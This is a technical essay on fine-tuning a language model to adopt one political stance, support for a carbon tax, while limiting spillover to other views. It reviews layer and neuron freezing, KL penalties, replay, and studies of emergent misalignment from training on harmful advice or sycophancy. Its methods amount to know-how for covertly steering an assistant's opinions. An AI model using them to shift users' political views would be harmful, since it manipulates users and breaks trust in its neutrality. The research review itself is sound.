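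Leaving reasons out of the training examples can make the new view less reliable. Anthropic reports that examples of good behavior were often not enough when it trained its Claude models, and that it got better results by teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others. A model trained on statements of support for a carbon tax without reasons may repeat them when asked directly but lose the stance when someone asks for a blog post or raises an objection.

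### A training set for the carbon tax

The following mixture is a starting point for an experiment. No one has tested it as a whole.

| Part | Answers | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 150 | Support for a carbon tax, in direct answers, essays and replies to objections |
| Linked | 30 | Positions that should change with the target, such as putting a price on emissions |
| Protected | 150 | The original model's own answers on half of the protected issues |
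| Generic | 150 | The original model's own answers on programming, cooking and other everyday tasks |

The target answers should use the assistant's ordinary tone, vary their openings, and give reasons specific to the tax from several political perspectives. Answers should be of similar length across all four parts, and no part should contain a test question. The other half of the protected issues must stay out of the training data, because a model can keep its stance on the issues it was trained on and still shift on the rest.

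Comparing the trained model only with the original won't show which part of the mixture caused a result. The developer also needs a few other training runs, and every run that includes the target answers should make the same number of passes over them.

| Run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Target and linked answers only | How much spillover there is to prevent |
| Protected and generic answers only | Whether the added data is neutral for this model |
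| All parts except the protected answers | Whether generic answers are enough |
| All parts, plus opposing answers on four to eight issues | Whether opposing data helps or overshoots |
| All parts, with target and linked answers reversed to oppose the tax | Which shifts depend on the stance itself |

The reversed run separates the effect of the stance from the effect of format. For each protected issue, let Δ₊ be the shift after training in favor of the tax and Δ₋ the shift after training against it. Then:

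Effect of the stance = (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 2

Effect common to both runs = (Δ₊ + Δ₋) / 2

Suppose the model's score on gun control rises by 0.12 after training in favor of the tax and by 0.08 after training against it. The stance adds or subtracts only 0.02, and the remaining rise of 0.10 comes from something the two datasets share, such as their tone or the generic answers. Adding opposing answers would be the wrong remedy for that shared rise. These estimates are rough if the original model already leans strongly one way, since the two runs then have unequal room to move.

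Opposing answers should stay out of the main mixture until the fourth run shows a benefit. The developer should report the issues they cover separately, because the training changes those stances directly and including them would distort the spillover score. The developer should compare the runs that favor the tax at points where the model's stance on it has shifted by the same amount. If the full mixture has less spillover only because it shifted that stance less, stopping the first run early would give the same result with 300 fewer answers.

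## Limiting how much and which parts of the model change

After preparing the training answers, a developer has to choose how strongly to train on them and which of the model's weights to update. The developer can adjust ordinary fine-tuning settings, such as the length of the run, and can also train only a few layers or freeze particular parts of the model. The evidence on freezing comes from studies of political stances, but the evidence on settings and layers comes from training models to give unsafe advice or flatter users, so it may not apply to politics.

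### How strongly to train

Several settings affect how far the weights move during fine-tuning. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the number of epochs is the number of passes through the training set. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The rank of a LoRA update limits how complex the change to the weights can be. Ideally, some combination of these settings would change the model's stance on a carbon tax without changing its other stances.

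Mukherjee and colleagues tried many such settings in their experiments on unsafe advice and flattery. A standard run used 2,048 answers. The answers for unsafe advice were about medicine or extreme sports, and those for flattery were about law or medicine. The other subjects tested included cooking and home repair. Across the five models, they varied the learning rate by a factor of a million. They tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 256, and on the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, they also varied the number of epochs, the weight decay and the amount of data.

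The rates in the trained subject and in another subject fall close to a straight line after a *probit transform*. This converts a percentage into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 16% becomes −1. The line is

Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, α is the intercept and β is the slope. A slope of 1 means that the other subject moves as far as the trained one on the probit scale, and a slope of 0 means that the behavior doesn't spread.

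Suppose a model gives unsafe advice 2.3% of the time in both subjects before training, which is −2 on the probit scale, and the slope is 0.63. Training raises the rate in the trained subject to 84%, or +1, a move of 3 units. The other subject moves 0.63 × 3 = 1.89 units, from −2 to −0.11, which is a rate of 46%.

In all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, a single line fitted the runs of all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. Changing the training settings mostly moved a model along its line and hardly changed the slope. On Qwen2.5-14B, using LoRA instead of updating all the weights changed the slope by at most 0.13, as did changing the weight decay. So if a low LoRA rank protects a model's other views, it probably does so by making the model learn less. The small effect of weight decay isn't surprising, because in full fine-tuning it pulls the weights toward zero, not toward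 their original values. A KL penalty instead restricts the update by penalizing differences between the model's answers and the original model's.

If political stances follow a similar line, gaining the last few points of support on the target issue would shift other views disproportionately. In an invented example, the original model supports a carbon tax in 30% of its answers and takes the left-leaning side of a protected issue in 50%, and the slope between the two issues is 0.3.

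| Support for the carbon tax | Left-leaning answers on the protected issue |
|---|---|
| 30% (original model) | 50% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 80% |

The first 50 points of added support for the tax bring 16 points of spillover, and the last four bring another six. An assistant that supports the tax in 95% of its answers is probably good enough for most purposes, so a developer should decide in advance how large a shift is enough and stop there.

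The line is less reliable for predicting a new model's behavior. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it on four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy (uncritical agreement) but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the new model's average. From extreme sports to medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models.

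Forecasting political stances across models would probably be harder still. Models trained to be safe presumably all start with a low rate of unsafe advice, so their lines begin in about the same place, but their political stances differ from the start. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, about 11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on race leaned right before any political training, compared with about 40% of Llama-3.2-3B's. A developer would have to fit a separate line for each model and each protected issue, using versions of the model saved during training.

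### Training only the last layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried training only three consecutive layers at a time and freezing the rest. For unsafe advice, the slope depended on which layers they trained. The slope from medicine to home repair was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three.

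The table shows what those two slopes would mean for the model in the worked example, which starts at 2.3% in both subjects.

| Unsafe advice in the trained subject | In the other subject, first three layers | In the other subject, last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 10% |
| 84% | 46% | 19% |
| 97.7% | 70% | 30% |

Unlike these lines, real ones don't all pass through one starting point. Mukherjee and colleagues found less spread at the same trained rate only once the model had learned the behavior well, so training the last layers may help little when someone wants only a small shift on the target issue.

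For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. On Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers also gave a lower slope than training the whole model in all ten pairs. The median difference was 0.28, about twice the largest change from LoRA or weight decay.

Training only the early layers can cause more spillover than training the whole model. In OLMo-3-7B trained on unsafe medical advice, the slope for spillover to extreme sports was 1.15 when only the first three layers were trained, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for only the last three. So a developer who freezes most of a model to limit spillover could increase it by leaving the wrong layers trainable.

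Much of the "unsafe advice" in these experiments was careless rather than malicious. The main judge, which counted an answer as unsafe if it left out a necessary caution, flagged 25.4% of 547,156 medical and home-repair answers. Stricter instructions from earlier research on harmful models flagged only 4.3% of the same answers. The last layers still had the lower slope under the stricter instructions. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored its answers against reference answers instead of using a judge.

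Nobody has a good explanation for the effect of depth. The features behind a broad change of character may be easier to alter at certain layers. To examine this, Mukherjee and colleagues computed the difference between a harmful model's average activations on unsafe and on safe medical answers, then added it to the original model's activations at one layer at a time. The original model gave the most unsafe advice when they added it at a middle layer, and often gave little when they added it at an early or late one. The slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Developers therefore cannot reliably choose which weights to train or freeze by finding the layers where added activations best produce a behavior.

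### Bad advice or flattery

Sycophancy was about as common in other subjects as in the trained one, whether the researchers trained the first three layers or the last three. A model that learned to flatter people about the law also flattered them about money and sport. Whether training later layers is worth trying as a way to change a model's view on a carbon tax depends on which of the two behaviors a political stance resembles.

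The results from GPT-4.1 look more like sycophancy. After Graham and colleagues trained it on economics, the mean shift on unrelated topics was 0.73 to 0.88 of the shift on economics. This ratio roughly estimates the slope, because the probit transform is almost a straight line near the middle of the scale, where these scores mostly lie. It is a bit lower than the slope of about 1 for sycophancy, but higher than the 0.56 to 0.70 (depending on the judge) that Mukherjee and colleagues found from medicine to home repair when they trained the whole model. GPT-3.5 gave similar ratios in Chen and colleagues' experiment, from 0.88 to 0.96.

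Llama-2-7B's ratio, by contrast, was about two thirds on the economy, similar to the slopes for unsafe advice, and less than a sixth on immigration. Developers can choose which layers to train only when they have the weights, so the open models are the relevant ones here, and the Llama-2-7B results give some reason to hope that the choice of layers would matter. But Llama-2-7B is an old, small model, and a newer open model may behave more like GPT-4.1.

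Political stances can also be compared with flattery and unsafe advice, though the comparison doesn't settle much. A model can flatter in the same way in any conversation, while unsafe advice depends on the subject. For example, a model has to know something about ladders to give bad advice about them. Political stances seem to resemble both. A partisan tone fits any topic, but supporting a carbon tax and supporting gun control require different arguments. If tone causes most of the spillover, training the last layers would presumably help less than it did for unsafe advice.

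### Finding neurons that respond on every topic

Zhang and colleagues designed InhibitFT to stop a political stance from spreading to other issues. The method freezes individual neurons instead of whole layers. Each layer of a model contains a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. For every token, each neuron computes a number, its activation, which scales what the neuron adds to the model's representation of the text.

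The first step is to train pairs of models that disagree. For each of the six topics in the IdeoINST dataset, from crime to science, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the original model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers. They did this with two Llama models and two Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, producing twelve fine-tuned models from each.

They then ran both members of a pair on the same questions and answers, and compared each neuron's activation in the two models at every token of the answers. The neuron's score is

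S = √[ Σ (a(right) − a(left))² / T ]

where a(right) and a(left) are its activations in the right-trained and left-trained models, and the sum covers all T answer tokens. Suppose a neuron's activations on three tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in the left-trained model and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 in the right-trained one. The differences are 0.4, −0.3 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.25, dividing by three gives about 0.083, and the square root is 0.29.

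For each topic, Zhang and colleagues selected the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. Neurons selected for all six topics counted as *general political neurons*, and the others selected for a topic counted as its *topic-specific neurons*. About 4.35% of all neurons were general, and about 0.65% were topic-specific for each topic.

To test whether these neurons affect the model's stance, the researchers used *activation patching*. They recorded the neurons' activations in a right-trained model as it processed a question, then inserted them into the same neurons of the original model while it wrote an answer. Patching the general neurons moved the original model to the right on every topic. Patching the topic-specific neurons mostly moved it on their own topic, with small shifts on other topics that Zhang and colleagues attribute to overlap between the topics. They found the same pattern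 in all four models. They also tested patching with two outside questionnaires, the Political Compass and a test of ideologies from the website IDRlabs.

InhibitFT uses this division in a new round of training on one topic. At every step, it sets the gradients of the general neurons' output weights and biases to zero, so they keep their original values while the rest of the model trains as usual. This is intended to make the model learn the new stance through neurons that affect only the target topic.

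Zhang and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, from 2025, that most of the political neurons were in the topmost layers. In the final version, which appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), they report that the neurons are in the middle and later layers.

### What the reported 20% measures

According to the ACL abstract, InhibitFT reduces the spread of stances across topics by 20% on average. That number probably comes from the tables in the 2025 version, which give the RMSE for each training topic. The RMSE is the root-mean-square change in stance over the five topics that the model wasn't trained on. All of these runs used right-leaning answers. The next table averages the results over the six training topics and compares the drop with the reported 20%.

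| Model | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Drop in RMSE | Relative drop | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.207 | 33% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.152 | 40% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.199 | 38% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.198 | 35% | 19.8% |

For three of the four models, the reported percentage is the absolute drop in RMSE multiplied by 100, not the percentage drop from the original spillover. InhibitFT removed between a third and two fifths of the original spillover, so the headline figure understates the result. The 20.3% reported for Llama-3.2-3B isn't close to either measure, since its RMSE fell by 0.152, or 40%. The text or the table may contain a mistake.

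Most of the spillover remains. The judge labeled each answer left (−1) or right (+1), so a change of 0.42 in the average score means about 21 in every 100 answers changed sides, compared with about 31 after ordinary training. Both numbers are too high for someone who wants to change an assistant's view on crime and keep its other views the same.

The drop in spillover might have come from training fewer neurons, regardless of which ones. To check this, Zhang and colleagues froze randomly selected neurons and found about as much spillover as with ordinary training. This control also shows roughly how noisy the results are. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model and training topic, freezing random neurons changed the RMSE by less than 0.08. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B trained on race, where the RMSE rose from 0.517 to 0.717. The table also lists 0.717 for the run on the economy, so one of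 the two figures may be a copying error.

Freezing the general neurons lowered the RMSE in all 24 combinations, but the size of the drop varied greatly. This table shows the relative drop for each combination.

| Training topic | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 49% | 38% | 51% | 49% |
| Race | 46% | 62% | 17% | 43% |
| Economy | 36% | 46% | 57% | 41% |
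| Immigration | 29% | 12% | 40% | 9% |
| Gender | 21% | 32% | 27% | 55% |
| Science | 8% | 40% | 23% | 16% |

Crime and the economy are the only topics where RMSE fell by more than a third on all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the RMSE after training on crime fell from 0.85 to 0.43, but after training on science it fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. That small drop, and those for immigration on the two 3-billion-parameter models, are within the range of the random-freezing results. A developer therefore can't count on getting the average drop in RMSE for a particular issue.

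Some of the variation across topics comes from the model's original stances and has little to do with the neurons. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.78 on both race and the economy, so these topics had the most room to move right. The RMSE includes both topics when the model trains on crime, but only one of them when it trains on the other. *PReSS* (2025), a study of how stable models' stances are under argument, found that unstable stances were more likely than stable ones to change when a model was prompted or fine-tuned to adopt the opposite ideology. A topic on which the original model's stance is unstable may therefore shift after almost any political training.

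### Whether the target stance survived

Zhang and colleagues say that InhibitFT preserves the shift on the trained topic, but they show this only in charts that compare the stance on each topic after ordinary training and after InhibitFT.

InhibitFT probably does more than weaken the training. If it only weakened the training, and spillover fell in proportion to the target shift, cutting spillover by a third would also cut the target shift by about a third. On race, where Llama-3.1-8B had plenty of room to move, a difference that large should be visible in a chart. But spillover can keep growing after the target stance has nearly reached the end of the scale, so slightly weaker training could produce much less spillover and almost the same target score. This is a real possibility because the models trained for six epochs. Comparing spillover at equal target shift would show whether InhibitFT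 does more than weaken the training.

There is little evidence that the models remained otherwise useful. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers for grammatical acceptability and for relevance to the question. The grammar scores were around 0.04 for every method, which is strange for fluent English if higher is better and 1 is the maximum. Such scores could detect a model that produces nonsense, but not one that has become worse at arithmetic or at summarizing a tax bill.

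### What the neurons may be doing

A "topic-specific" neuron can be selected for several topics, because a neuron counts as "general" only if it is among the top 5% for all six. For example, a neuron selected for crime, race, the economy, immigration and gender that narrowly misses the cut for science counts as topic-specific for each of those five. InhibitFT leaves it free to change, although changing it to teach a new stance on crime could also shift the model's views on the other four. A developer could instead freeze every neuron selected for both the target and at least one protected topic, then check whether the model can still learn the target stance.

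The overlap among the six lists is also surprisingly large. If each list contains 5% of the neurons and 4.35% are on all six, then 87% of the neurons selected for any topic are selected for every topic. This is consistent with a shared political direction, but it could also happen because some neurons have large, variable activations and so differ a lot between any two fine-tuned models. Freezing random neurons doesn't rule that out, because random neurons would mostly lack such activations. A better control would be to train two models on opposite answers about something harmless, such as whether to plan a vacation in detail, and freeze the neurons that differ most between them. If that also reduced political spillover, the neurons wouldn't be specifically political.

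Squaring the differences also discards their sign, so a neuron that is more active in the right-trained model can get the same score as one that is less active in it. *Fairness Pruning* used a similar unsigned score to look for neurons involved in demographic bias, and selected both neurons that pushed toward a stereotype and neurons that pushed against it. Setting them to zero made the bias unstable instead of steadily reducing it. Freezing is gentler because frozen neurons keep doing what they did before. But some of the frozen neurons may have been able to counteract the spread, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the ones that cause it.

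Patching also differs from freezing in that it changes a neuron's activations, while InhibitFT fixes the neuron's output weights. A frozen neuron's activation can still change, because it depends on earlier layers that continue to train. Mukherjee and colleagues' result with added activations is another reason for caution, since the layers with the strongest effect on behavior were not the ones that determined how far training spread. The patching tests therefore don't explain why freezing works, and the evidence for InhibitFT comes from the RMSE results.

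Zhang and colleagues also tried cutoffs other than 5%. A higher cutoff freezes all the neurons that a lower one does, plus some more. The average RMSE on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.51 with a cutoff of 2.5% and 0.42 with cutoffs of 5% and 7.5%, but it rose to 0.58 with a cutoff of 25%. This rise is puzzling, because if changes to general neurons caused the spillover, freezing extra neurons shouldn't bring it back. Their explanation is that a high cutoff no longer separates general from topic-specific neurons well. Perhaps the model then can't learn the target stance through topic-specific neurons and learns it through other weights that affect every topic. Developers need to tune the cutoff, and should do so on different questions from those used for the final test.

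### Where the tests fall short

InhibitFT's tests used only right-leaning answers, on models that mostly leaned left to begin with. The results may not hold for training a model to support a carbon tax, which would usually mean moving a left-leaning model further left. Direction mattered in GPT-4.1, where generic training data nearly eliminated right-leaning spillover but only halved left-leaning spillover.

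With 100 questions per topic, as in the patching tests, and only two labels for the judge (GPT-4o-mini), random variation could account for a difference of up to about 0.14 in a typical comparison of two models on one topic. This hardly affects the averages. Removing that much noise from the Llama-3.1-8B figures would lower them from 0.63 and 0.42 to about 0.61 and 0.40 and raise the relative drop from 33% to 35%. The lack of a neutral label matters more, because a model that goes from balanced to slightly partisan answers may get the same score. The test prompt also asked for answers with a recognizable political leaning, as in Chen and colleagues' study, so ordinary users' questions may produce less spillover.

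The most serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues reported spillover only for the six topics they had used to choose the general neurons. When they trained on crime and tested on race, for example, they had already used models trained on race to decide which neurons to freeze. They also tried InhibitFT on the two outside questionnaires, but reported only the grammar and relevance scores. A fairer test would choose neurons from four topics, train on a fifth and test on the sixth.

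Even a successful test of that kind would leave the carbon tax problem mostly unsolved. The six topics are broad, and the economy topic includes taxes, wages and welfare. A neuron that affects answers to all economic questions but not to questions about race would count as topic-specific, so InhibitFT would let it change. With InhibitFT, changing a model's view on a carbon tax might leave its view on abortion intact but still shift its view on the minimum wage.

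### Trying these methods on a carbon tax

Ordinary training, stopped at several points, should come first because every other method needs it as a comparison. At each saved point, the developer can score answers as for or against, then convert the rates for the carbon tax and each protected issue into probit values. The developer can then fit a line for each issue across the saved points. If every answer in a test falls on one side, the rate has no finite probit value. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by adding half an answer to the count and one to the total, so 0 out of 256 becomes 0.5 out of 257. This may be the only step possible through a company's fine-tuning service, since the later steps require access to the weights.

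The next two runs can use the same data, with one training only the last three layers and the other only the first three. Each run needs its own range of learning rates, because a rate that suits the whole model may produce little learning when only three layers are trained. If training the last three layers can't produce the chosen target shift, low spillover from that run isn't useful. If it can, the slopes will show whether the new stance spreads like unsafe advice or like flattery.

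This experiment would also test whether changes to the general political neurons that Zhang and colleagues found in the middle and later layers carry a stance from one issue to another. If they do, training only the last layers would update many of these neurons, and spillover should stay high. If spillover falls as it did for unsafe advice, the neurons' location may mean less than it seems to, because differences between two trained models build up as text passes through the layers. Late neurons could therefore get high scores even when earlier layers caused the difference.

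Freezing neurons should come last because it takes the most work. To choose which neurons to freeze, the developer needs left-leaning and right-leaning answers on several issues and two trained models for each issue. Some of these issues should be close to the carbon tax, such as fuel standards and income tax, or the method can't separate the carbon tax from related issues. The developer must keep other protected issues out of the selection so that they can serve as a test. The developer should also be careful with linked issues, because a neuron that affects both the carbon tax and congestion charges may carry a change that the developer wants to keep.

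## Penalizing departures from the original model's answers

Freezing layers or neurons limits which weights can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's other answers stay the same. Developers can control those answers more directly by comparing them with the original model's during training and penalizing differences. No experiment appears to have tested such a penalty on political stances, so the evidence comes from models trained to give harmful advice, flatter users, cheat on coding tests or mention goblins.

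### The objective

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes a task loss, which falls as the sample answers become more probable. The penalty adds a second term:

Total loss = task loss on the carbon tax answers + λ × average KL divergence on the penalty prompts

The *penalty prompts* are questions on which the model's answers should stay the same, and the weight λ sets the cost of changing them. For each prompt, the training program computes the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to each possible answer, and compares them:

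KL(original ‖ trained) = Σ P(original) × ln[P(original) / P(trained)]

Suppose the original model supports a gun control law in 70% of its answers and opposes it in 30%, and that training on the carbon tax would change the split to 40/60. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.6) = 0.39 − 0.21 = 0.18

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

The penalty grows roughly with the square of the shift. A change from 70% to 65% support adds only 0.006 nats, about a thirtieth as much as the change to 40%. The penalty therefore strongly discourages a reversal on one issue but barely discourages a small shift. If forty protected issues each moved by five points, the total penalty would be about 0.23 nats, not much more than the penalty for one issue that moved by thirty.

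Real answers contain many tokens, and the program computes a divergence at each one. Suppose a single word decides whether a 200-token essay supports or opposes the gun law, and the model's predictions for the rest of the essay, given that word, are the same as before. The divergence for the whole essay is still 0.18 nats, but the average per token is only 0.0009. Training code often uses that average, so the penalty can be tiny even though the model has changed its position. Penalty prompts that ask for a short answer with the position stated first reduce this problem.

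### Which prompts to penalize

In one experiment in *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried seven ways to keep its other answers harmless, using only about 300 examples of good behavior. A KL penalty on those examples gave a better trade-off than more elaborate methods, such as penalizing changes in the model's activations. Adding the same examples to the training data was not enough. The model had not written those answers, so training on them mostly taught it to imitate that dataset. The penalty instead compared the model's probabilities with those it assigned before this training.

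The penalty prompts also have to be similar to the questions whose answers should stay the same. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model began to confirm wrong answers too, including wrong claims about capital cities and medicine. Examples of correcting users about divisors stopped it from confirming wrong divisors, but examples about capitals did not. Results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that penalizing changes on abortion would do little to protect the model's view on the minimum wage.

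One question per issue is probably too few. Azarbal and colleagues also taught a model to assign colors to points on a plane according to an accompanying word, then changed the rule for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. When they added one word from another category to the training data, the model relearned that word but improved little on other words. Adding five words from a single category also improved accuracy on categories missing from the data.

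The penalty must exclude linked issues, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish a reasonable change from spillover. In the earlier probability example, support for a linked claim should rise from 0.41 to 0.76 when support for the carbon tax rises from 0.3 to 0.8. That change has a KL divergence of 0.28 nats, so the penalty would be larger for it than for the unwanted reversal on gun control.

Including the linked claim in the training answers doesn't solve the problem if it is also in the penalty. Suppose that every sample answer supports the claim and that the question appears equally often in both parts of the objective. The total loss is then lowest when

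Share of supporting answers = (1 + λ × original share) / (1 + λ)

With an original share of 0.41 and a penalty weight of 1, support for the claim stops at about 0.71. If the carbon tax entails the claim and support for the tax has reached 0.8, the model's positions are now incoherent, because it supports the claim less than the tax. The target issue has to stay out of the penalty because, by the same formula, support for the tax itself would stop at 0.65 if it started from 0.30.

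A developer who takes penalty prompts from ordinary conversations should therefore remove questions about emissions, fuel prices and anything else on the list of linked issues. The developer should keep questions about protected issues close to the target, such as the overall level of taxation. But penalizing changes in those answers may also limit changes in the model's views on nearby linked issues, so the developer should check that those views still change as intended.

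### The direction of the penalty, and replay

KL divergence is not symmetric. *Forward* KL, the version used so far, averages over the original model's answers, while *reverse* KL averages over the trained model's. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) describes forward KL as measuring whether the trained model keeps answers the original model was likely to give, and reverse KL as measuring whether it produces answers the original model was unlikely to give.

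| Change in the share of supporting answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| From 70% to 40% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| From 80% to 99% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| From 99% to 80% | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Forward KL gives the larger penalty in the second row, where a minority position nearly disappears, while reverse KL gives the larger penalty in the third, where a rare position becomes common. Forward KL is therefore better at preserving balanced answers on protected issues, and reverse KL is better at preventing new extreme answers. Forward KL is also easier to compute, because the developer can generate the original model's answers once and reuse them, whereas reverse KL requires fresh answers from the model as it trains.

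Neither direction of KL divergence is always better at preventing forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two in a toy model, using them as objectives for learning a new task rather than as penalties. To gain 0.9 on the new task, the model lost 0.64 on the old task with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. But reverse KL caused less forgetting when the model could represent several separate peaks of probability.

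Replay is a simple substitute for the forward penalty. The developer samples the original model's answers to the penalty prompts and adds them to the training data. Averaged over many samples, the loss on these answers equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant, so reducing one reduces the other. With few samples, the match is poor. If the original model supports a policy 70% of the time, five sampled answers will all support it in about one case in six, and repeated training on them would push the model toward always supporting it. Sampling many answers to each question and making few passes over them is safer.

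Replay's main advantage is that it works through any company's fine-tuning service, whereas a KL penalty requires access to the model's probabilities and control over the training loss. For a developer who has the weights, the penalty adds little overhead. With LoRA, the training program can recover the original model by switching off the added matrices, so it doesn't need a second copy in memory.

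### Why the broad change is easier to learn

In the earlier experiments on bad medical advice, mixing in good advice failed to keep the model's harmful behavior within medicine, but a KL penalty on answers outside medicine worked. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. As *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the explanation, a model can become harmful in general with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become harmful only in medicine, and the general change is also more stable.

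The size of the change matters because fine-tuning moves away from the original weights in small steps, so it tends to reach a nearby solution first. Making a model support a carbon tax while keeping its other views might require a larger change than making it lean left in general, though nobody has measured this for political stances.

Changing the training schedule doesn't seem enough to find a narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one harmful dataset. None of the strong runs had better alignment on general questions at a similar or lower training loss.

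A narrow solution produced with a KL penalty may not last. Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty made the harm general again. If spillover behaves the same way, a developer who uses a penalty to confine a change to one issue could bring the spillover back by later fine-tuning the model to be more polite. Every later round of training would then need the penalty too, followed by a new test.

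### Five defenses compared

Kaczér and colleagues compared a KL penalty with four other defenses on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the models on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. A good defense would preserve the harmful behavior in the trained subject and keep it out of other answers. Similarly, a developer who changes a model's stance on one political issue wants the new stance to hold on that issue without affecting other answers.

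The first defense was the KL penalty. The second penalized changes in the model's activations at every fifth layer. The third added a direction for "evil" to the activations during training, so that training would shift the weights less in that direction. The fourth, inoculation prompting, put an instruction to be malicious in the training prompt. The last mixed ordinary, harmless examples into the data.

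Kaczér and colleagues tried four versions of this mixing. One used random examples from a public dataset. Two used examples selected because the original model assigned them much higher probability than deliberately harmful models did, one with refusals and one without. The fourth, replay, used answers generated by the original model. The results below for selected examples are from the version without refusals.

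An LLM judge scored the answers to 24 general questions and to 30 questions from each trained subject. The table shows the 7B model's results, averaged over the four datasets. The mixing methods added 5% extra data. The paper's main comparison uses a replay run with 20%, so the table uses the 5% replay run, which the paper reports separately.

| Method | Harmful answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained subject |
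|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Replay | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the spread to other subjects and kept the answers coherent, but it nearly halved the behavior in the trained subject. Selected examples and replay avoided that reduction. The activation penalty had no effect, and its results barely changed as the weight rose from 0.01 to 1, so even the largest weight may have been too small.

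On the 32B model, replay preserved the trained behavior better than any other defense (42.9%, against 44.4% with ordinary training) and reduced incoherent answers from 7.7% to 1.8%. It was less effective at keeping the effects of training on harmful medical advice from spreading to other topics. With 5% replayed data, the model gave harmful answers to 11.4% of general questions. Raising the share to 20% cut that to 2.3%, and the model still gave bad medical advice in about 62% of its answers.

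Each figure comes from one training run. For the KL penalty on legal advice, the paper reports 2.2% harmful general answers in one place and 3.0% in another at the same weight, so small differences between methods mean little.

The KL penalty performed worse here than in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, probably because of where each team applied it. Azarbal and colleagues computed it on separate examples, but Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful training examples, so it directly opposed the behavior they were teaching. The results on medical advice at different penalty weights show this conflict between the penalty and the training.

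| Weight | Harmful answers, general questions | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The penalty still did more than weaken the training. At a weight of 0.03, it halved the harmful answers elsewhere without reducing the bad medical advice. At 0.1, bad medical advice fell to 36% and harmful answers elsewhere to 1.6%. A rough calculation suggests that stopping ordinary training early, at the same 36%, would have left about 12% harmful answers elsewhere. This assumes that the two rates follow a straight line on the probit scale, as they did in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments.

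### Tasks the model could not learn

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the defenses interfere with harmless training. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions whose symbols had new meanings, such as plus and times swapped, so that 4 + 2 equals 8. In the other tasks, it answered questions about Faroese texts and solved school math problems. The model learned the school math by reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and a program rewards good ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

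| Task | Ordinary training | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal arithmetic | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Plus and times swapped | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Minus and division swapped as well | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| All four symbols rotated | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Questions in Faroese | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School math | 90.7% | 87.7% |

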